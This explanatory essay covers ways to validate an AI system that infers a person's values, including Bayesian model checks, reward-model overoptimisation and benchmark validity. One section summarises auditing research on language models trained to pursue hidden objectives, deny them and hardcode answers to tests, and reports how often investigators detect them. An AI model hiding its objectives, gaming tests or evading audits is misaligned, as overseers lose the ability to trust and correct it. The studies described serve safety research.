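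An invented example shows how this can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. People rate 100 comments as toxic or not. They think only "yes" is reasonable for 30 comments, only "no" for another 30, and either answer for the remaining 40, where they say "no". One AI judge finds the same answers reasonable but says "yes" to those 40, so it agrees with people on just 60 comments. Another judge gets 10 of the clear comments wrong but says "no" to all 40 unclear ones, so it agrees on 90. The second judge would score higher on the usual test, even though it gave 10 unreasonable answers and the first gave none.

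Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every answer they find reasonable. In the later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, they tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using these fuller ratings, though the gap may be much smaller on other tasks.

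Ana's developer could also let her answer "either" or "it depends". If Ana says that both the promotion and more time at home would be reasonable choices, a scan that favours one and a log that favours the other may both be accurate. A firm preference in the value model would then go beyond what she said. But she might answer "either" to avoid an uncomfortable question, so the developer would still want to check whether she does so mostly on sensitive comparisons.

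A different problem arises if the measures are about different things. Suppose the questionnaire is 95% accurate about what Ana says she values, the choice model is 95% accurate about what drives her choices, and the true answers to those two questions match on 83% of comparisons. If the errors are independent, the measures agree about 77% of the time, and the formula gives each an accuracy of about 0.87. Neither measure has that accuracy about what Ana says she values or about what drives her choices. Collecting more comparisons would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this.

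The developer could add an interview and a record of Ana's spending, to have two measures based on what Ana says and two based on what she does. If the two in each pair agree with each other much more than with the other pair, a model with one set of right answers will fit badly. But the same pattern would appear whether the questionnaire and the interview shared an error about what drives Ana or both accurately recorded what she says she values. The developer therefore can't determine from the rates of agreement which disagreements are errors.

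## Checking the fitted model, and what a good fit does not show

When the measures disagree, the developer can also check each one separately for faults, starting with the model she fitted to Ana's log. Most standard checks involve simulation. She invents a person with known values, uses the model to generate a year of that person's choices, and examines either the choices or what the software infers from them.

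The checks rely on three ideas from Bayesian statistics. The prior lists the values the developer considers plausible before seeing any data, with a probability for each. The posterior is the same list with the probabilities updated by the data. The likelihood is the probability a model assigns to the data.

In the table, "code" means whether the software calculates correctly, and "statistics" means whether the data and the model can support the numbers. The claim about values is that the numbers describe what Ana values.

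| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Fault it can detect | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior predictive check | The prior and the choice rule, without data | Simulated years | Starting assumptions that imply absurd behaviour | Statistics |
| Parameter recovery | Simulated choices from values the developer knows | Recovered values beside the originals | Too little data, or values that no amount of data would fix | Code and statistics |
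| Model recovery | Simulated choices from each rival model | How often the right model wins | Rivals that the data can't separate | Statistics |
| Simulation-based calibration | Many simulated people drawn from the prior | A histogram of ranks | Bugs, and misstated uncertainty | Code |
| Posterior predictive check | The fitted model and the real log | Simulated years to set beside the real one | Patterns that the model leaves out | Statistics |
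| Held-out likelihood | A model fitted to part of the log, and the rest of the log | The probability it gives to the hidden choices | Fitting noise | Statistics |
| Sensitivity analysis | Several choice rules and priors | A value model for each | Conclusions that depend on one assumption | The claim about values |

### Simulating people before looking at Ana

Suppose the developer wants to be open-minded, so she gives the difference in value between staying late and going home a very wide prior, a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Under the usual choice rule with $b = 1$, someone with a difference of 3 stays late about 95% of the time. When she simulates people from this prior, about 77% of them stay late on more than 95% of evenings or on fewer than 5%. She has unintentionally assumed that most people make the same choice almost every evening. With a standard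 deviation of 1.5, only about 5% of the simulated people are that consistent.

This is a prior predictive check. *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, a guide for users of the Stan statistical software, recommends it for finding priors that are too strong, too weak or badly placed. *Comment on Modelling in Cognitive Science* points out that priors which researchers call "uninformative" can turn out to be very informative when one works out what behaviour they imply.

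Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, advise researchers to create fake data as soon as they have an experiment and a set of models. Researchers can use these data for parameter recovery, which *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* describes in four steps. They estimate a model's parameters from real people, simulate behaviour from those estimates, fit the model to the simulated behaviour, and compare the new estimates with the original ones.

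The results depend heavily on how much data each simulated person provides, so the simulation should copy the real study. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* did this. It took 100 combinations of parameters from the fits to real participants and ran each one through the original experiment 100 times. For Ana, the developer would simulate 250 working evenings. If the true difference in value is 1, the estimates will typically miss it by about 0.14. But if only 20 of those evenings clash with something at the children's school, the typical error for those 20 is about 0.5. The developer would then know, before fitting anything, that the log provides little evidence about school plays.

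Researchers often report parameter recovery as a correlation between the original and recovered values. In *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer*, this correlation was 0.75 for one model's single parameter and above 0.9 for every parameter of the other model. Correlation ignores scale, so the developer should also compare the values directly.

Parameter recovery can expose the ambiguity between Ana's consistency and the strength of her values. If the developer simulates someone with $b = 2$ and a difference of 0.5, and the software estimates both, it may well return $b = 1$ and a difference of 1. But developers commonly fix $b$ at 1 in both the simulation and the fit. Recovery then looks excellent because every simulated person has $b = 1$, which may not be true of Ana.

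Model recovery applies the same idea to whole models. The developer simulates data from each rival model, fits all the rivals to each dataset, and counts how often the model that generated the data wins. The anxiety study compared a value model, in which people generalise because they learn values for similar things, with a perceptual model, in which they generalise because they confuse what they see. The value model won on 104 of the 120 datasets it had generated, and the perceptual model on 101 of its 120, so the wrong model won about one time in seven. In *How the self-concept structures social role learning*, every model clearly won on its own data. A developer who wants to know whether Ana stays late for recognition or out of habit should run this test first. If the log doesn't record when the firm announced who had stayed, the comparison may pick the right model little more often than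 chance.

### Checking the software's uncertainty

Testing the software on one simulated person can't show whether it reports the right amount of uncertainty. Even a correct 95% range misses the true value 5% of the time, so a single miss may not indicate a fault in the software (*Bayesian Workflow*, 2020). *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts et al., 2018) introduced a more thorough procedure.

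1. Draw a value from the prior.
2. Simulate a year of choices from that value.
3. Fit the model to those choices, and draw 99 values from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 are smaller than the value from step 1.
5. Repeat all this for perhaps 1,000 simulated people.

If the software works, the count is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. This follows from an identity that *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* (2022) describes: averaged over simulated datasets, the posterior should equal the prior. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the value and $y$ for a simulated dataset,

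$$p(\theta) = \int p(\theta \mid y)\,p(y)\,dy$$

A histogram of the counts should therefore be roughly flat. If the software reports Ana's values to within 0.05 when 0.14 would be right, the true value will often fall above or below all 99 draws, and the counts will pile up at 0 and 99. If the reported margin is too wide, they will bunch in the middle. If the estimates are consistently too high, the counts will shift towards 0.

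Software that ignored the choices and returned the prior would pass this check, because the original value and the 99 draws would all come from the same distribution. Parameter recovery would catch this fault, since the recovered values would be unrelated to the originals. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) points out more generally that the quantities researchers rank determine which faults they can find. Ana's developer should at least rank the exchange rate between status and time with her children, because the report depends on it.

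The procedure also takes a lot of computation, because the model must be fitted hundreds of times, and it tests the software across everything the prior allows, most of which is nothing like Ana. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, propose a version that checks whether the inference works for the data actually observed. One of their three examples is a joint model from neuroscience, fitted with neural networks, which is closer to Ana's pipeline than most textbook cases are.

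A perfectly flat histogram shows that the software correctly computes what follows from the model's assumptions. It would be just as flat if the developer had assumed that people tend to choose what they value less.

### Comparing simulated years with the real one

So far the developer has learned nothing about Ana. In a posterior predictive check, the developer picks a feature of the real log, calculates it for many years simulated from the fitted model, and sees whether the real value would be unusual among the simulated ones. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, extended the method to measures of misfit that depend on the model's unknown parameters as well as on the data.

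Suppose Ana stayed late on 182 of her 250 evenings, or 73%. The simplest model gives a 73% chance that she stays late on any evening. It passes a check against the total because the developer fitted it to that total.

But suppose 50 of the evenings fell just before a deadline, and Ana stayed for 48 of those (96%) and for 134 of the other 200 (67%), a gap of 29 percentage points. In the simulated years, deadlines make no difference, and the gap is typically about 7 points in either direction. A gap of 29 would almost never occur, so the model has failed.

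This failure affects the report on Ana because the model had been counting deadline evenings as evidence that she prefers work. When the developer adds a separate effect for deadlines, the estimated difference in value on ordinary evenings falls from about 1.0 to 0.7 (with $b$ still at 1).

The check works only for features that someone thinks to examine. If the developer had not thought to check deadlines, the simple model would have passed. *The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021) explains that a pass means the observed data are consistent with the model, which is much weaker than saying the model is right.

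The developer can compute held-out likelihood without making such a guess about what to look for. Binz and colleagues used this score for Centaur, where lower is better. It penalises a model that has memorised the quirks of particular evenings. If the hidden evenings follow the same pattern as the rest, the model without deadlines scores about 0.59 and the model with them about 0.54. The improvement looks small, and the developer could not have learned from a score of 0.59 that her model was missing the main reason for a fifth of Ana's evenings.

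Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017) make a similar complaint in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*. Researchers usually compare several models and keep the one with the best balance of fit and simplicity, but this procedure selects a model even if every candidate is bad. Palminteri and colleagues argue that researchers should also simulate each model's behaviour and reject any model that can't generate the effect it is meant to explain.

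Wilson and Collins describe a gambling task in which a bad model could do well in a comparison of fit. A participant chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines, one paying out 20% of the time and the other 80%. One possible model, the choice kernel, ignores winnings and makes people likely to repeat their recent choices. A participant who has found the better machine will mostly stay with it, so the choice kernel predicts her next choice well and could easily beat a model of random button-pressing. But these predictions rely on her real previous choices. Researchers can reveal this flaw by simulating the model from the beginning, using only its own previous choices. It then settles on the worse machine as often as on the better one, because it never learns which pays more.

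A program that predicts Ana's late evenings only from the fact that they come in runs would have the same fault. In a simulated year, the runs of late evenings would start at random instead of before deadlines.

### Two explanations with the same likelihood

Suppose the developer now notices that Ana's manager asked her to stay on 130 evenings and that she stayed every time. In one model, Ana can't refuse him, so those evenings reveal nothing about what she wants. In another, she values his approval so much that she gladly stays whenever he asks. Both give the same probability to everything in the log. By Bayes' rule,

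$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid D)}{P(M_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid M_1)}{P(D \mid M_2)} \times \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the models and $D$ is the log. If the likelihoods are equal, the middle fraction is 1, and the developer ends up with exactly the odds she started with. If the two models agree on every log that Ana could have produced, they also generate the same simulated years and earn the same held-out score. No check of fit can separate them, and this covers the reversed value model behind the 73% example as well.

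She can use a sensitivity analysis to find out how much her conclusions depend on the choice of assumption. She refits the model under each assumption she considers reasonable and compares the conclusions.

| Assumption | Evenings that count | Late | Inferred difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana was free to go home every evening | 250 | 73% | +1.0 |
| She wasn't free before deadlines | 200 | 67% | +0.7 |
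| She wasn't free when her manager asked | 120 | 43% | −0.3 |

A positive number means Ana values staying late more than going home. The last assumption reverses the sign, so the report on Ana depends on whether she could have said no to her manager. Data from more evenings of the same kind wouldn't settle that, but the developer might ask Ana's colleagues what happens to people who refuse, or observe what she does under a different manager.

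She should vary the prior in the same way. With 250 evenings, the prior makes little difference. If it is centred on zero, reducing its standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 moves the estimate from just under 1.0 to about 0.9. With only the 20 evenings that clash with school events, an estimate of 1.0 would shrink to about 0.8 under the wider prior and 0.5 under the narrower one. Where the data can't separate two quantities, as with $b$ and the difference in value, how the software splits them depends on the prior, however long the log is.

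Sensitivity analysis comes closer than the other checks to testing the claim about values, but it can only show that the claim is fragile. Even if every row had come out positive, Ana might still have been acting under some pressure that the developer hadn't thought to include.

### Picking the best of a thousand options

A model that predicts past choices well can also go wrong when an AI uses it as an objective, something to make as large as possible. Suppose the AI draws up 1,000 possible plans for Ana's next year and recommends the one with the highest score. Each score is

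$$S = V + E$$

where $V$ is the plan's real value to Ana and $E$ is the model's error. Let both be normal and independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan should score about $3.24 \times 1.41 \approx 4.6$. To find how much of that is real, we can use a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give for errors of this kind. With both means at zero, it is

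$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = s \times \frac{\text{var}(V)}{\text{var}(V) + \text{var}(E)}$$

The plans' true values and the errors have equal variance, so the winning plan is worth about 2.3 to Ana and the other 2.3 of its score is error. Picking the highest score favors plans whose scores were raised by error.

The developer's earlier checks could easily miss this. Across all 1,000 plans, the errors average zero and scores correlate with real values at 0.71, which would look very good in most of psychology. The overstatement appears only among the highest-scoring plans, the only ones the AI would recommend.

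Still, a plan worth 2.3 is far better than a random one, and the best available would have been worth only about 3.2. With normal errors, searching through more plans always helps on average. Increasing the standard deviation of the error to 2 would reduce the chosen plan's real value to about 1.4 and raise its predicted value to 7.2, but Ana would still be better off than if the AI hadn't searched.

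That reassurance disappears if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that they are occasionally enormous. If the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$ for any $x$ above 1, then one error in 1,000 exceeds 10 and one in 8,000 exceeds 20. Real values are still normally distributed, and fewer than one in three million exceeds 5. If a plan scores 20, a huge error is by far the most likely explanation. For a high score $s$, the expected real value is about $4/s$, which is 0.4 for a score of 10 and 0.2 for a score of 20.

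The best of 1,000 plans then typically scores about 11 and is worth about 0.4 to Ana. If the AI had chosen the higher-scoring of just two plans, she could have expected about 0.5. The longer the AI searches, the more it finds the model's worst mistakes, and in the limit the winning plan is worth no more than a random one.

An error this large can have an ordinary cause. Ana attended three award dinners in the year her log covers, and the model may have learned from them that public recognition makes an evening more attractive. It would then give an enormous score to a plan with an award dinner every night, because the log has no evidence of where the effect stops.

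### How reward models fail under optimisation

Researchers have measured this problem mostly in reward models, the models of human preferences that developers use to tune chatbots. Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target, suggests that this tuning will work only up to a point.

Finding that point with human raters would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a second reward model as the ground truth. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised chatbots against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score, and recorded the gold model's scores for the results.

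The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the score that they were optimising kept rising. For picking the best of $n$ answers, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the chatbot would normally produce. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then declines. Gao and colleagues proposed this formula based on searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they extended the search to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance.

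Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors, more optimisation always helps on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even after extra length stops improving the answers.

Ana's developer can learn only a limited amount from the experiment because a model stood in for people. The experiment measured how far a reward model departs from its labels, but not any further gap between those labels and what people really want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, citing Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall, as judged by GPT-4, in methods that train a chatbot on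 comparisons without a separate reward model.

More data helps less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat optimisation as picking from a series of normal draws with the help of noisy comparisons, much like the plans above. They prove that the attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed divergence from normal behaviour, or $d^2$ in the earlier notation. If $K$ isn't the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 40%. The formula also implies that a developer with few comparisons should optimise less.

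Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, fit the square-root curve well. But a curve in $\log M$ without the square root fit nearly as well for the smallest reward models, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the slow growth is better established than the square root. The theory also assumes normally distributed rewards, and the reference standard was again a model.

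### Whether benchmark scores predict performance in use

If optimisation changes how well a reward model works, a test on ordinary pairs of answers may not predict how useful the model will be. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top models, higher scores on RewardBench, the standard test, went with worse results after training.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder replacement for RewardBench in which a reward model usually has to find the one good answer among four. They also used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with their performance on this task.

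When Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a chatbot, however, all the reasonably good ones gave similar results, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Some of the top scorers did badly, especially those built from a different base model than the chatbot. The researchers conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

The two results are compatible because picking from 16 answers stays close to what the chatbot already produces, where the benchmark is informative, while training can move the chatbot much further from its original answers.

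In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The reward models' accuracy at ranking answers correlated at less than 0.4, and sometimes negatively, with the language models' improvement as scored by another reward model. The paper also explains why accuracy can mislead even when the chatbot doesn't exploit errors in the reward model. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the chatbot starts out much likelier to give the mediocre answer. If it is trained on the correct rewards, it can keep giving the mediocre answer for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 gets the chatbot to the best answer sooner, but it would score lower on an accuracy benchmark. Shang and colleagues devised a measure of accuracy that ignores some harmless errors, and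 it usually predicted improvement better, though still not well.

Reward models can also be right for the wrong reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasoning, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores on three benchmarks were within 0.6 points of each other. A chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even though its reward kept rising.

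Lai and colleagues then looked at the reasons behind the correct verdicts. In their illustration, a person says that a presentation went terribly, and the reward model correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but the reason it gives is that the reply has bullet points. A chatbot trained with a reward model that favors bullet points will learn to use them. Across the three benchmarks, RRM-32B gave a poor reason for 37% to 62% of its correct verdicts, and Qwen3-14B for 20% to 40%.

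The comparison involves only two reward models, and Lai and colleagues' grading of the reasons deserves some suspicion. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons matched them. When they tested Gemini 3 Pro itself, it had the lowest rate of poor reasons on all three benchmarks, as one would expect of a model graded against its own answers. They did check its judgments against human annotators. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar failure without relying on written reasons. A reward model with 7 billion parameters pushed a chatbot towards longer answers, while one with 72 billion kept their length much more stable. There too, a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily mean a better chatbot.

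*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) is closer to Ana's case because it tests reward models on the preferences of individuals. It reports that its scores correlate significantly better than those of other benchmarks with how reward models later perform, both when they are used to pick the best answer and when they are used for training.

Ana's developer has only one person to test on, but she can still test the value model on the kind of plans an AI would use it to choose. She could have the model score 1,000 plans for Ana's next month, mix the ten highest-scoring plans with ten chosen at random, and ask Ana to compare them without seeing the scores. If Ana likes the top ten no better than the others, the developer shouldn't let an AI optimise for those scores on Ana's behalf, even if the model predicted Ana's evenings almost perfectly.

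## Testing the whole pipeline on subjects whose values are known

A blind comparison of plans still relies on Ana's judgment, which the report calls into question. The developer can instead run the pipeline on a subject whose values she has set herself. Because she knows these planted values, she can score how fully the pipeline recovers them. Parameter recovery does this for one fitted model with simulated choices, but other subjects let her test more of the pipeline.

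| Subject | What the experimenter knows | What she can test | How the subject differs from Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated person | The reward function and every bias | The choice rule and the fitting step | Has no brain, and makes only the mistakes that someone programmed |
| Person whom the experimenter pays | What each outcome pays | Every step, including the decoder | The values are small sums of money and last for one session |
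| AI model trained towards an objective | The training data and the behaviour they produced | Whether an investigator can find a value that the subject denies | Researchers can copy, rerun and measure it exactly |

In all three cases, the known values are the ones that drive the subject's choices. Nobody seems to have planted a value that a subject would endorse only after informed reflection, and it isn't clear how anyone could.

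### Simulated people with chosen biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked whether software could learn a person's biases along with her values. They placed simulated people on 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Most of these people had a particular bias. Myopic ones saw only nearby rewards, and overconfident ones underestimated the risk of slipping into a penalty square. Others let a small reward beside the path tempt them away from a large one. There were twelve kinds in all, counting a perfect planner and a version of each kind that also made random errors.

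Shah and colleagues scored an inferred reward function by giving it to a perfect planner and measuring the percentage of the maximum true reward that the planner collected. The score approximates how much of the possible benefit a person would get from an AI acting on her behalf.

| What the software assumed about the person | True reward collected (average) |
|---|---|
| She always chooses the best option | 67% |
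| She follows the Boltzmann rule | 80% |
| Nothing fixed, but it could first study her on tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| She is close to rational, with details to be learned | 86% |
| Nothing | 3% |

The version in the last row collected the same 2.6% for all twelve kinds of person, which suggests that the rewards it inferred hardly depended on the person being observed. This is roughly what Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect.

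It was also the best at predicting what people would do. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, while the other versions that used a learned planner predicted 60% to 64%. A version that used an exact planning formula predicted only 26% of those moves but recovered 98% of the reward. High accuracy is hard to reach because several moves are often equally good. A developer who judged these models by held-out choices would therefore have picked one that had learned almost nothing about what anyone wanted, and she could not have discovered this without planted values.

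Shah and colleagues were rather pessimistic overall. For the perfect planner, learning the choice rule with a neural network recovered about 87% of the reward, compared with 98% for the exact formula, and they judged that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. But in their own results, learning the biases did better overall. The exact formula recovered only 9% of the reward from someone who made random errors, and averaged 72% across all twelve kinds of planner.

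The simulated people also made mistakes in the same way on every grid, an assumption that Shah and colleagues call very strong. A failure on simulated people is therefore more informative than a success. If the pipeline can't recover values from someone built to satisfy its assumptions, there is little reason to trust it with Ana. If it succeeds, Ana may still make a kind of mistake that nobody thought to program into the simulated people.

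### Paying people to want something

An experimenter can also use money to set how much a real person values something. She hands out tokens that are worthless in themselves and promises to buy back red ones for $1 and blue ones for $3. If a participant prefers more money to less, and the sums are large enough to outweigh boredom or the fun of the game, the participant will value a blue token as much as three red ones. Economists call this induced value. *Experimental economics* (Smith, 1976) sets out the theory behind it, on the premise that the decisions of suitably motivated people in a laboratory can help test theories about the wider economy.

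Krajbich and colleagues (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value*, tried to read an induced value from fMRI scans. They studied public goods, such as a park, which people can enjoy whether or not they help pay. If a person's share of the cost rises with how much she says she values the park, she has a reason to understate that value.

In each of 50 rounds, a participant belonged to a group of 5 to 25 people and saw how much an abstract public good would pay her if the group bought it. The amount was either low (up to $2) or high ($8 to $10), and it appeared alone on the screen while the scanner recorded her brain activity. She then reported "low" or "high". The group bought the good if the reported values added up to more than its cost of $5 per person. After the experiment, a classifier guessed from each scan whether her amount had been low or high. She owed more tax in rounds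 where her report and the guess differed.

The classifier was right 60% of the time in a preliminary experiment with 14 people and 56% of the time in the main experiment with 10. Guessing would score 50%. The 56% figure has a standard error of 4 points, so on its own it is hard to distinguish from guessing. Both results are poor for such an easy question, since the low and high amounts were at least 6 dollars apart. If errors in different readings were independent, a majority vote over readings of the same value would need about 65 readings to be right 95% of the time at 60% accuracy, and about 185 at 56%.

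Because the amount was on the screen, the classifier may have learned to tell large numbers from small ones rather than to detect value. The experimenter could check this by showing the same numbers in rounds that pay nothing.

Participants almost always told the truth, and their groups achieved 93% of the greatest possible gain from the public goods, compared with 23% for the best theoretical scheme without scans. But the group's decision depended only on the reports, and people were honest because of what they believed about the scanner. The experimenters had told participants the method was 60% accurate, and participants guessed it would be right about them 64% of the time. The 93% is good evidence that people respond to the prospect of detection, but it is little evidence of how well anyone can decode a value.

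A decoder that did well on induced values might still fail on values that nobody is paying for. Khaw, Grab and colleagues (2015), in *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*, studied what people say they would pay for environmental proposals, which have no market price. These amounts did not correlate with brain activity within individuals or across the group, except that for some participants they correlated with activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region associated with cognitive control. Khaw and colleagues conclude that this brain activity differs profoundly from that for ordinary goods. That would be a problem for a developer who wanted to train a decoder on tokens and then use it to decode Ana's feelings about her children. However, participants may have been bad at putting a price on the proposals, in which case the study doesn't test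 the decoder.

Paying participants also lets the experimenter give them false beliefs. Suppose green tokens pay 1 dollar and yellow ones 2, but participants first see a misleading sample in which green tokens paid 4. Many will choose green. The experimenter knows that they want the money and are wrong about which color pays more. A pipeline that infers a taste for green tokens therefore makes the same error as one that infers Ana likes long hours, when she had expected the promotion to shorten them.

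### AI models that deny their objectives

Simulated people and paid volunteers usually don't dispute the result. Developers can train an AI model to pursue an objective and then train it to deny having one, so it is the closest match to Ana, who disagrees with the report.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they score recipes higher for containing chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. They also trained the chatbot to exploit these supposed preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the chatbot. The three teams with access to its internals and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the chatbot messages, did not.

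The comparison is only suggestive, because the second group had just one team. It is still discouraging for Ana's developer, since the chatbot's training data is a complete record of how it acquired its objective, and the equivalent for Ana would be a transcript of her whole life.

*Diff Mining* (2026) finds some of the same planted beliefs by comparing the finished chatbot's word predictions with those of the model before the extra training. Words such as "chocolate" stand out. When the test uses Spanish text, colour words stand out, which matches a planted belief that reward models like colour words in Spanish answers. The method needs a copy of the model from before it acquired the beliefs, so it can't be used on Ana, because nobody has a scan of her from before she acquired her values.

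Researchers can also check whether they have found a cause, as Ballesta and colleagues did by stimulating monkeys' brains. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted three objectives in each of two language models, including one to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The method found internal features whose most typical contexts named the objective outright. Suppressing these features reduced the behaviour from 100% of test cases to none. However, the mousse objective was barely hidden, since the model recommended the dessert at every opportunity.

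Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the largest set of such subjects for *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on conversations that showed it and others on documents that described it, and used one of two methods to train each copy not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

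The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool has a second AI write many openings, which the model continues as plain text rather than as a conversation. The training against confession may be less effective in that format. Tools that read or altered the model's internals, the nearest equivalent to a brain scan, did worse, even though researchers can measure those internals without the noise of fMRI.

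The method of planting mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about 2 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which combination produces models most like a future model with real objectives of its own. Ana's developer has the same problem, and would overrate her pipeline if she tested it only on values that were easy to find.

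One tool, which altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a better version, with success of about 83% to 91%, compared with 42% to 44% without it. But this improvement comes from the models trained on documents, which Sheshadri and colleagues had found easier to audit.

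The investigator also missed behaviours when it had evidence of them. Sheshadri and colleagues had trained one model to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. A tool that reads the model's internals found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The investigator had summaries that described this directly, but it mistook the enthusiasm for a wish to please. The last step of Ana's pipeline could fail in the same way, producing a bad report from good scans and a good fit.

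Each of these subjects also has one narrow behaviour added on top of everything else, which probably makes that behaviour easier to find than a value that developed alongside many others. The models also had quirks before anyone planted a behaviour, and the benchmark counts a correct report of one of these quirks as a miss.

### Tests that need no right answer

Software testers often can't tell whether a program's output is correct. If a program forecasts next month's weather, for example, nobody has the right answer to compare the forecast with. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the test oracle problem as the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. An oracle is whatever is used to make that distinction.

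One response is metamorphic testing, which *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and Sanchez, 2016) reviews. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, and checks whether it does. Someone who can't calculate the sine of an angle by hand can still check that a program gives the same sine for 40 degrees and 140 degrees. If the two results differ, at least one is wrong.

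Ana's developer could make several changes to the data she already has:

- Swap the labels "option A" and "option B" throughout the log. The value model should stay the same.
- Record time with the children in three-hour evenings instead of hours. The exchange rate should change from an hour and a half per step up in standing to half an evening, and the advice based on it shouldn't change at all.
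- Replace "mother" with "father" in the written material. If the report now finds that Ana puts her children first, part of it came from an assumption about mothers.
- Exchange every work outcome with a family outcome, in the log and in the labels on the scans. The system should now report that she values her children above status. If it still reports the opposite, it wasn't using her data.

Each of these tests has a definite pass or fail, because only the descriptions of the choices and scans change. Tests that change the questions Ana answers are less clear-cut. Reordering the questions, or translating them into another language she speaks well, should not change her values but may change her answers, in which case a faithful pipeline will return a different result. The developer should compare the difference with how much Ana's answers vary when she repeats the same questionnaire. Translation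 can also change a question's meaning, since the nearest word for "status" in another language may suggest wealth or rank.

A program that gave everyone the same report would pass every test in which the output should stay the same, so the developer also needs tests in which it should change. The reversed value model still passes every test on the list, because a change that preserves Ana's values also preserves their opposites, and a change that swaps two values also swaps their opposites.

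### Looking for values where there are none

A negative control is a test on a case where there is nothing to find. In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotions the people were feeling. A type of analysis that was common at the time found active voxels in the salmon's brain, because it tested thousands of voxels separately. If noise alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a voxel look active, a brain image with 8,000 voxels will contain about eight false positives. The active voxels disappeared when Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

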